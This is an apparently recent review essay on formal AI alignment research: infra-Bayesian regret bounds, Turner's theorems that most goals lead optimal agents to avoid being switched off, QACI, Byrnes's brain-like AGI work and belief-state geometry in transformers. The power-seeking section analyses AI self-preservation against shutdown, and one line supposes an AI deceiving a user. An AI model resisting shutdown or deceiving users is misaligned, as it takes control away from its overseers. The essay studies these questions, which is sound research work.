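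$$\max_{\theta}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over every environment consistent with $M$, including ones that react to what the learner did earlier.

In the example with the ball, a learner that takes 0.45 every round has no regret relative to the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.6", even if red comes up 60% of the time. But if the class also includes the hypothesis "at least 0.55", and that is true as well, the learner has to average close to 0.55 or more per round, because the bound covers every true hypothesis in the class. So the learner can still do better in a favorable environment if one of its hypotheses describes what is favorable about it.

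The result easiest to relate to AI concerns robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a robust one they only fix a set of distributions, and the environment may pick any member each time. The bound holds under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, $S$ and $A$ in number, and the learner can always see which state it is in.
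- Experience comes in $T$ separate episodes of $H$ steps, and each episode starts afresh.
- The environment always stays within the set of distributions that some hypothesis in the class allows.
- The environment has at least one permitted way of behaving under which no policy can expect more than 1 unit of further reward in an episode.

There is then an algorithm whose regret is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}\big),$$

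where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. With 100 times as many episodes, it falls by about a factor of 10.

An earlier bound for the same problem grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better when $T$ is large enough. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes better at about $S^7A$ episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions.

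The algorithm's forecasts come from something like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if it is true and the market's forecasts differ from its predictions. Another bettor makes money if the forecast reward is higher than the actual reward. Because the algorithm sets prices that keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep winning forever, which limits how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. The learner then chooses actions that either earn close to the guaranteed reward or reveal something that distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses.

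Running this takes an impractical amount of computation, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove lower bounds. These don't quite match the upper bounds, but if the forecasts can be made accurate enough, they show which classes of hypotheses a learner can master at this sort of rate. A second application, to a simpler kind of problem without states, improves on the bound in Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The new bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, rather than to the square of that number.

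This is a full theorem about a precisely described learner, so it ranks high on precision. The theorem applies to agents that have a manageable list of states and start over after each episode. A language model working on someone's computer has no such list, and its environment doesn't reset if it deletes the wrong files.

### Fifteen people build one

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They implemented the sets and the update rule for problems with no states. In the simplest test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. One pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always picks the second machine because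 its minimum probability of paying out is higher. Aryal and colleagues compare this agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of extreme values for the two probabilities, but they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second machine.

A harder test includes a trap. One machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 70% machine also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign any probability to being in a risky world.

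| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

A Bayesian with the right expectations does at least as well on median regret in both settings. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of not needing the right expectations, but its regret is higher as a result where the world is mostly safe. Each pull of the worse machine there adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose that machine 99 times, without ever taking the risk of finding out that the other one was harmless.

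The agent's regret also grows in proportion to time, unlike that of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, so the implementation doesn't test the recent theorems. It is evidence that the definitions can be coded and that they produce the intended caution.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a closed box with $10 only if it expects the agent to leave an open $1 behind. Leaving the dollar pays better on average once the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to leaving it at that point. But the programmers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. One critic of the theory makes a similar complaint about an earlier method, which adds an infinite reward for any action the predictor failed to foresee, so that the worst case never includes such an action. The critic thinks this only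 returns the answer the modeller put in. Kosoy responds that the interesting case is learning. In repeated games of this type, ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to find the best policy, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably finds it under a condition that excludes some of the stranger versions of the game.

### What the wider agenda still lacks

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's plan for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that considers every computable environment, and lists its problems. Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses one of them, realizability, and several others remain.

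One problem is traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Suppose action A leads permanently to a good outcome and action B to a bad one in one world, and the reverse is true in another. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has only one try, so no learner can have low regret in both. Regret bounds avoid this problem by excluding irreversible mistakes, but those are the mistakes that people worried about advanced AI most want to prevent.

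A second problem is computation. AIXI can't run on any computer, and fast learning algorithms exist only for classes of environments that are too simple to describe the real world. A third problem is that standard theory defines an agent's goal in terms of what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that "we still have most of the work in front of us". The undated funding request *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists as current topics traps, interactions between several agents, and how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from reusable parts. The group, Kosoy and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in a year and wanted to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

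### Three people who understood it

In early 2023 a mathematician published a mostly critical review after three and a half months on a fellowship with Kosoy as mentor. The reviewer reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world then fully understood the original series of posts. The following month Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. The series' authors now advise newcomers to start elsewhere, because its notation is obsolete and it wasn't written for teaching.

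The reviewer expected the long mathematical posts to solve the problems listed at their start, but found mostly definitions and conjectures, and rarely a good property proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. A companion piece, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, compares the guarantees of the two theories. The reviewer concluded that infra-Bayesianism seemed better than the classical theory at handling unrealizable worlds, but couldn't tell by how much. The later regret bounds, from 2024 and 2025, partly answer this complaint.

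They don't answer the reviewer's other complaint, about relevance. The best argument for studying ideal agents is that strong systems resemble them. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's chess moves by reading its network, but anyone can prove that a perfect player won't fall for a four-move checkmate, and AlphaZero is close enough to perfect that it won't either. The reviewer doubted that the first dangerous AI would be anywhere near that close to an ideal. They expected something more like Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind, and asked whether understanding how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would have helped British generals predict him.

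Kosoy argues for doing the theory first by analogy with cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure shows exactly which assumptions someone has to check, even though it can't stop people from using their birthday as a password. This argument doesn't depend on current networks behaving like infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy also argues that experiments alone can't support confident conclusions about new kinds of systems at new scales, because extrapolation needs a theory. Every basic question about agents matters, in Kosoy's view, because an AI that lacks some basic aspect of agency is probably too weak to protect humanity, while an AI that has an aspect nobody understands is probably misaligned.

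Many critics would accept these reasons for wanting a theory of agents, although the second half of the last argument seems too strong, because people have bred reliable guide dogs with little understanding of how dogs think. But the evidence that this particular theory is the right one is still mostly Kosoy's judgement and the quality of the theorems. When a reader asked how anyone might build approximate infra-Bayesian systems that could compete with large networks, Kosoy declined to speculate in public because the answer might be dangerous. That may be wise, but it removes one way for outsiders to test the theory's relevance. A later reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it underrated and asks who else is working out what large numbers of automated alignment researchers should do.

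Exactness has already exposed one serious flaw, which in an informal account of value could have gone years without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, defines an agent's goal by which computations the universe runs, and its mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have negative value. The 2023 reviewer pointed out that such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the torment wouldn't offset the ice cream's value. Kosoy knew about the problem and suggested that in a finite universe a hell would at least take up room that a heaven could use. The reviewer wasn't reassured and treated physicalism as a failed framework. Arb Research lists a paper by Marcus Ogren, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, among the agenda's more recent outputs.

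### Most goals leave the off switch alone

People have long argued that an AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Alex Turner and co-authors turned this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021.

Suppose a robot can press one of two buttons. One switches it off for good. The other keeps it on, and it then goes to the kitchen, the workshop or the garden and stays there. A goal gives each of these four end states a reward, and only long-run reward counts, so an optimal robot chooses the end state with the highest reward.

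A robot with four possible end states might get a reward of 1 for being off, 0.6 for the kitchen, 0.3 for the workshop and 0 for the garden. The optimal robot would then switch itself off. But any four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and being off has the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the optimal robot stays on. None of these goals rewards survival itself, but staying on leads to three of the four states where the highest reward could be.

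The theorem generalizes this. If the long-run outcomes available after an action $a$ include a relabelled copy of all those available after another action $a'$, then for most goals $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be optimal for an agent that cares enough about the future. Here "most" means that, for any probability distribution over goals, among all the versions of it produced by shuffling the states, at least as many favour $a$ as favour $a'$.

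Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average over goals of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot has a power of 3/4 while it is on, the average of the highest of three such rewards, and 1/2 once it is off. This definition does not by itself imply that optimal agents tend to seek power. In a small environment in an appendix, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be optimal.

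The example also shows two limits unrelated to neural networks. First, the theorem counts goals, but designers don't choose goals at random. If they give the highest reward to being off, the robot switches off, regardless of what it would do under the other 23 goals. Second, the result depends on what a goal can refer to. Suppose the robot still has three buttons after it is switched off, none of them does anything, and a goal can reward whole sequences of button presses. Three sequences then begin with switching off and three begin with staying on, so neither choice is favoured.

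### From optimal policies to trained ones

The usual objection is that trained networks aren't optimal policies. If Turner's later claim about reward is correct, they may not even be optimizing for it.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), takes a first step by extending results about power from optimal policies to nearly optimal ones. How much room for error this gives can be worked out for the robot. Suppose its long-run reward per step always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best available, and the four rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot may then switch itself off whenever being off is within $\varepsilon$ of the top reward, which happens for a share

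$$\tfrac14+\varepsilon-\tfrac14\varepsilon^4$$

of goals. An optimal robot switches off for 25% of goals, and one with $\varepsilon=0.1$ does so for at most 35%. At about $\varepsilon=0.25$ the guarantee that most goals favour staying on disappears. For a large network doing an open-ended task, nobody knows $\varepsilon$.

A second paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022), does not assume that the agent is optimal. It covers any decision procedure whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting. Suppose every setting that makes the robot switch off has three rearranged versions that make it stay on, and no two switch-off settings share a rearranged version. Then at least three-quarters of the settings in each family of rearrangements make the robot stay on. The result applies to agents that maximize reward, agents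 that settle for "good enough", and some that choose partly at random.

Experimenters could check this condition by training 24 networks on the robot's choices, one for each way of shuffling the rewards, and counting how many stay on. Eighteen would stay on if training reliably produced a network that chose the highest reward, but the count could be anything if the networks mostly learned some unrelated habit, such as pressing the left-hand button. The theorem doesn't establish how often real training meets the condition, especially in situations unlike those the network trained on.

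Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar address that last case in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training leaves an agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received, and prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This comes closer to describing trained agents, but they still assume that the agent has a goal and pursues it competently.

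Turner later said in a forum comment that he sometimes fantasized about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, though he still endorsed the 2022 paper as correct, relevant and not trivial. He had also stopped trusting people to use even the better results carefully. A speaker at an effective altruism conference had cited those results as showing that most reward functions encourage power-seeking, but Turner said they didn't show this for trained systems. He also didn't think Krakovna and Kramar's paper had made progress on the incentives of trained networks.

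Turner objected to how people used the results, not to any error in the proofs. The title probably contributed to the problem, since readers can easily take "optimal" as praise.

### A goal that nobody can evaluate

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is Tamsin Leake's proposal for stating an AI's goal entirely in mathematics. It was partly a response to an alignment plan by Kosoy, in which the AI uses mathematics to work out who its user is and what that user values. Leake thought it was hard to predict whether such mathematics would pick out the right part of a person's mind, and looked for something simpler to identify.

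In Leake's proposal, a researcher receives a file containing a question, spends some time on it, and saves an answer in a second file. Both files are exact strings of bits that really exist. The AI's goal is given by a formula that depends on what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question, such as "What should the AI's goal be?" The formula has to locate the two files within a mathematical description of the universe, swap in the new question, and find the answer that would have followed. This was half of the plan at Orthogonal, the organization where Leake developed the idea. The other half was to design an AI that would act to fulfil any such formula.

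*Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* states the whole goal mathematically, and Leake and Persson believe their version "has most critical details filled in". Few alignment proposals specify the AI's goal this explicitly. But nobody can compute the formula, because it involves weighing possible universes, each of which would have to be run in full to find the researcher and the two files.

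The length of the shortest program that prints a given book is exactly defined, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can find such lengths. People can still reason about them. They can be sure that the shortest program is shorter for a book that repeats one sentence 10,000 times than for most novels of the same length. Leake hoped that a capable AI would reason about QACI in a similar way and act on its best guess about the formula's result.

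The gap between exactness and usefulness is wider here than for a regret bound, because nobody has proved that the formula picks out what it is meant to. To find the files in other possible universes, the formula splits each universe into "the file" and "everything else". *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* admits that in most universes this would return "garbage", and expresses the hope that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise. That hope is precise enough to be false, but neither observing a real AI nor watching the researcher answer questions would settle it. Someone could test the idea on a toy universe small enough to run every alternative, with a short string as the question and a simple program in place of the researcher. Success there would still not show that the method could find a particular file in a universe the size of ours.

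## Does borrowing from an established science make a framework testable sooner?

Kosoy, Turner and Leake started from their own definitions and then had to argue that real systems fit them. Steven Byrnes, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers started from existing sciences. Byrnes used neuroscience, which has many experiments. Shai and Riechers used computational mechanics, a branch of physics with equations for predicting random processes.

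### A brain in two parts

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually copy or reinvent the brain's main learning algorithm and build a very capable AI around it. He wants to work out beforehand what such an AI would be motivated to do. He begins by dividing the brain into what *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* calls the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, meaning that its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. It is comparable to a neural network that starts with random settings. Byrnes says this is how the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn, which together make up over 90% of the human brain by volume. Genes still determine much about these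 parts, including their learning rules, their large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. The definition would still hold if 50,000 patches of cortex each had a different learning rule.

The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. From birth, it follows rules that genes specify, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. It also sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewards high social status, so their similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills and motives.

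Mice run from a dark shape that grows larger overhead, because it is often a bird about to strike. Evolution can't attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because which neurons there represent such shapes depends on what each mouse learns. The reaction needs a separate visual system with fixed wiring, and the brainstem has one. Byrnes says he would put both systems into an AI, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited the brain's duplicate sensory systems as an example of clumsy design.

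The designer of a brain-like AI has the same problem as evolution. The AI might have a concept of curing Alzheimer's disease, but that concept would be somewhere in an enormous learned structure with no labels, so the programmer couldn't just write code that makes the AI want to cure the disease.

### What a neuroscientist could refute

Much of this is about real brains, so some possible observations would count against it.

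| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The cortex, striatum and cerebellum do nothing useful until they have learned | A useful newborn behaviour that one of them controls without any earlier learning |
| The hypothalamus and brainstem do little or no learning from scratch | Large, flexible learning systems in either |
| Each sense generally has its own route to the Steering Subsystem | Inborn reactions to a sense that reaches only the cortex |
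| The finest wiring at certain input layers is random | The same fine wiring in genetically identical animals |
| One circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem underlies both compassion and the wish to be liked | Either drive surviving intact without the circuit |

Byrnes published the first claim in 2022. The next year, Blumberg and Adolph argued that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, but gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Their paper, which Byrnes came across in 2024, supports the claim, although researchers had already reached a similar view of newborns by 1991.

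Newborn behaviour is a difficult test because there are several ways to explain away an awkward result. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. Newborns do stick out their tongues when they see this, but they also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. If an infant really does something useful, it may have learned to, since a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds and learning can start in the womb. If learning can't explain the behaviour, the brainstem may be controlling it. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they make the claim much harder to refute than it looks.

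The best evidence against Byrnes's claim comes from a reader of his post who clearly knew the neuroscience. When experimenters keep an animal's eyelids shut so that it has never seen anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles. The reader added that animals can navigate fairly well when their eyes first open. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth, and Byrnes suggests that the cortex might learn from those. An experimenter could test this by blocking the waves. If the visual cortex still helped the animal as soon as it could see, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

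The same reader asked what "randomly initialized" means in an organ that grows and learns at the same time. Byrnes proposed testing instead whether future code that does what the cortex does, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The reader agreed that it might. This test avoids the question of which moment counts as the brain's starting point, but nobody can carry it out until such code exists.

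Byrnes's argument for random wiring is partly arithmetic. An adult's cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so even if it encoded nothing else, it would have under a fifth of a bit for each cell. That rules out separate instructions for every cell but not a short rule that wires them all in a regular pattern. More direct evidence is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of comparable cells, though Byrnes isn't sure that vertebrates do too. The reader was willing to concede the cerebellum and the fruit fly, but pointed out that connections between layers of the cortex are quite specific.

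Neuroscience doesn't give Byrnes settled premises. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the brain much as Byrnes does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably disagree strongly. Byrnes can't tell how mainstream his view is, because few neuroscientists frame the question this way.

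Byrnes's confidence comes mostly from having spent years assuming that the hypothesis is true and trying to explain facts about the brain and behaviour under that restriction. He thinks a false assumption would quickly have led to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations he likes. That is some evidence, but Byrnes himself judges whether an explanation is good, and Lakatos would have asked how many of those facts were known beforehand.

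Byrnes's claims are at least specific enough to correct. In 2024 he removed the thalamus and a region called the pallidum from the Learning Subsystem, which reduced the subsystem's share of the brain from 96% to "over 90%".

### From the hypothalamus to a reward function

Byrnes hopes to use the parts of the Steering Subsystem behind kindness, guilt and the sense of fairness. He infers that intelligence doesn't require them, because some people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack several of these instincts and still understand the world well. An AI built like a brain would therefore lack them unless someone found out how they work and put them in.

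It is hard to see how social instincts could work, because the Steering Subsystem has no access to learned concepts and so can't tell directly whether a friend is happy. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint that began as a 2024 forum post, proposes that one circuit can produce both compassion and the wish to be liked. It describes compassion as roughly wanting a friend to feel pleasure, and the wish to be liked as roughly wanting the friend to feel pleasure while thinking about you. The same circuit can produce both drives because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the friend is probably thinking about you anyway. *Social drives 1* places this circuit in a handful of hypothesized groups of neurons, which researchers could look for.

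Even if researchers found every group where Byrnes expects it, nobody would yet have a safe AI. Future AI would have to learn the way Byrnes thinks brains do, and programmers would have to turn the circuit into a working reward function. The resulting AI would also have to stay kind when it thinks faster than people and no longer depends on them. Experiments on brains can't show that it would, and no such AI exists to test.

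In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes says he finished his first sketch of the social circuit in late 2024 and spent the following year trying to apply it. He found the alignment work much slower than the neuroscience. Questions about aligning brain-like AI lack the many existing experiments that help answer questions about the brain, and there is no guarantee that they have an answer.

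He has two rough plans and thinks both have "severe issues", which may have no solution. One is to plant a particular desire in the AI directly, such as wanting to follow the law, but he doubts that the desire would keep its meaning as the AI learned and its concepts changed. The other is to base the reward function on human social instincts. Here he mainly worries that those instincts may only work well in an agent that runs at human speed in a human society, where nobody has overwhelming power.

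The same review mentions several revisions. Byrnes published what he calls an important correction to his 2024 account of liking and admiring, and added to his 2022 chapter on the alignment problem. He isn't sure he still agrees with everything in one of his 2025 posts about AIs that keep learning. A colleague found a critical mistake in a draft about social drives, which led to a complete rewrite. For 2026 he planned to make progress on either solving the alignment problem for brain-like AI or proving that it has no solution. He wants to write draft code for reward functions and work out which parts people could test in advance.

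Byrnes also guesses that systems like today's language models will stop improving before they reach what he calls AGI. If he is wrong, the reward function may matter much less. He admitted that these systems hadn't plateaued by the end of 2025, and they have kept improving quickly since. This progress weakens his forecast but doesn't refute it, because the forecast has no date.

### A figure worked out before training

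Shai and Riechers can make much more exact predictions, because computational mechanics specifies what an ideal observer should believe after every possible sequence of symbols.

A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip, and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at a random moment doesn't know which state the machine is in and has to work it out from the symbols.

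| Read so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Coin flip is next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The three probabilities in each belief add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle. Certainty about a state is a corner, and complete ignorance is the centre. To calculate the next point, let $\eta$ be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table of the chances that the machine prints $x$ as it moves from each state to each other state. After the observer reads $x$, the new belief is

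$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

This formula gives the position of every belief before anyone trains a network. More complicated machines have infinitely many possible beliefs, whose points can form fractals, shapes with similar detail at ever smaller scales. The hypothesis is that a network trained only to predict the next symbol will contain the same shape in its activations. The table shows that this shape contains more information than next-symbol predictions, since three of the beliefs give a 50% chance that the next symbol is 0 but give different probabilities for the symbol after that.

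### What the 2024 experiment found

Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) with small versions of the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They generated the training data from Mess3, a process that has three hidden states and three symbols. An ideal observer's possible beliefs about the current hidden state form a fractal.

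For each input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, the running total that successive layers read and add to. They then used linear regression to find the flat slice of this 64-dimensional space that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the fractal appeared in that slice. The average squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of around 0.02 in each probability.

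A regression with 64 inputs can sometimes produce a pattern that isn't really there, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression put all the points near the centre of the triangle.

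A second process prints two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about it, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. This time the researchers found the figure only by combining the activations from all layers, not in the final layer or any other single layer. They explain that the network can merge beliefs with the same next-symbol prediction just before its output. This explanation is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify where the figure should be, so they had some freedom in where to look.

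The distances between points in the network's figure matched the distances between the calculated beliefs very well ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched differences in the next-symbol predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). The network had therefore kept information useful only for later predictions.

The result could have turned out differently, because computational mechanics establishes what information an ideal predictor needs, but not that a network will arrange it so that linear regression can find it. A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit problem perfectly without this arrangement, so the finding that training tends to produce it is empirical. Shai and colleagues noted that their 2024 experiment had not directly tested whether the network uses the figure.

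The 2024 paper already lists Shai and Riechers at Simplex, an organization that Filan (2024) called new that September in *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Shai had been a neuroscientist at Stanford, and Riechers had turned down a tenure-track post in physics. An undated appeal from about the same time describes Simplex as two people seeking money for four more. They had seed funding from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a commitment of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August 2025, Simplex had a grant from the Astera Institute, according to Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*.

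### Larger figures, interacting agents and a real language model

The first extension dealt with how a transformer could calculate beliefs. The formula updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all the earlier symbols at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a version of belief updating that attention can carry out. The physics alone didn't predict the details of this version, so the researchers had to add facts about the network's design.

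The second extension, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), compared two exact predictions. It ran five small processes side by side and gave each combination of their outputs a single symbol, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional description. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while one that tracked the five processes separately would need $5\times 2=10$.

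In the trained network, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. Tracking every combination would have required 135 dimensions to reach 95%. The main network had only 120 dimensions, so it could not have used 135, but a network with 480 gave similar results.

The researchers then disturbed the processes so that tracking them separately made predictions worse. Networks still began by tracking them separately, which takes fewer dimensions, and gradually added more. This suggests that training favours breaking the world into parts, even when that makes predictions somewhat less accurate.

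A third study, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to two simulated agents, with each agent's output serving as the other's input. Two of its four researchers had also worked on the five-process experiment. *Beliefs in feedback* proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as the observer watches. For two agents with three hidden states each, where the second agent has three possible actions, tracking them separately takes 10 dimensions instead of 26.

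Transformers trained on one such pair represented both agents' beliefs almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The researchers also tested whether the networks used these representations, which the 2024 experiment had not done. They replaced the representation of one agent's belief with that of the belief that would have followed from a different history. The network's predictions then moved about 98% of the way towards what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict.

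Ehrlich and colleagues also reported that some processes didn't respond well to these replacements. Separate tracking can fail when the observer sees coarser data, in which several symbols look the same. That could be a problem for ordinary text, which seldom records everything that each person in a conversation did or noticed.

They also proved that any joint sequence of symbols can be described as two agents in feedback, even if no agents produced it. Like the formula for competing values in the first section, this description fits everything, so calling something a pair of agents predicts nothing by itself. The testable part is the claim about how many dimensions a network uses and where it puts them.

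All of these experiments used artificial data from known processes. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar geometric figures in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Levinson was an independent researcher with a scholarship and computing time from Simplex. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so there was no calculated figure to compare with. Levinson instead grouped 16,384 features from one layer of the model and looked for groups whose activity formed a triangle or a pyramid.

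This produced 13 candidates. A group of features can form a triangle by accident, so Levinson tested whether position inside the triangle predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 passed in at least one of two settings. None of three randomly assembled groups passed, based on the figures in the results table, although one did according to the table's caption.

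Levinson also tried to push the model from one corner of a figure to another and checked whether the text changed accordingly. The best candidate scored 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358, higher than the other seven real candidates in the test. The best candidate seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It was also the only one that did well on this test and passed the prediction test, but it passed the prediction test only for points near the corners, where one feature may be enough. It failed in the middle of the triangle, where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

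### Questions the physics was built for

The first paper on belief-state geometry contained a falsifiable prediction. Shard theory needed a separate project, the maze experiments, to produce one, and the natural abstraction work still had no major experiment after its first few years. Borrowing clearly helped the belief-state work, because the borrowed theory came with a formula for calculating a geometric figure from a known process. Byrnes could also cite evidence from the start, but specialists interpret the findings he borrowed in different ways, and he has no similar way to calculate what a particular experiment should show.

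The advantage shrinks as the data become more realistic. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the full belief geometry of natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, and would be impossible to calculate in practice. A real model would have to compress it, and the theory did not yet predict what the model would keep. They also noted that any source of text counts as a hidden process if the process can have infinitely many states. The claim that language has a belief geometry therefore rules out nothing until someone can calculate at least part of that geometry.

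A more basic objection is that computational mechanics was built to explain what an ideal predictor must keep track of, while alignment researchers want to know what an AI will try to do. A chess player who is trying to lose needs to understand the position as well as one who is trying to win. Similarly, two AIs could have the same picture of a user's beliefs, and one could use it to help the user and the other to deceive them.

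Alignment also depends heavily on how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) used the same approach and found that it gave no prediction about sequences the network hadn't trained on, so the paper had to base one on the design of transformers instead. The theory is also best suited to optimal prediction, and no real model predicts optimally. Simplex listed this among the main risks in its early funding appeal.

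The appeal also included a more modest use for the work. Researchers have many tools for finding concepts inside networks, but they rarely know the right answer unless the network was trained on an artificial process. Levinson tried the search method on such a network before applying it to Gemma. It found all five hidden processes, though the match was only moderate, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61. Such a check is valuable even if belief geometry never explains an AI's motives. Catching an AI in a lie also requires some way to compare its statements with what it represents as true.

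The neuroscience Byrnes borrows is closer to the question alignment researchers are asking, since the hypothalamus and brainstem strongly influence what animals want. But neither framework has a counterpart to the belief formula that would predict a trained system's goals from its training environment.

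## Is informality a normal early stage of research?

Shai and Riechers could make an exact prediction in their first paper because physicists had already worked out the definitions. Wentworth, Pope and Turner had to find their own. The most charitable explanation for their informal writing is that a new field has to start informally, and that exact statements come later.

### Wentworth's rule

The 2023 reviewers complained that Wentworth relied on intuition and examples where he should have made precise claims. He replied that researchers should "only add formality when it's the right formality". A definition can be exact and still describe the wrong thing, and if it does, any proofs built on it are wasted. Wentworth knew that a useful theory had to cover finite distances, but he didn't yet know how to handle the approximations, so he wrote proof sketches with about as much detail as he expected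 to carry over to the eventual theory.

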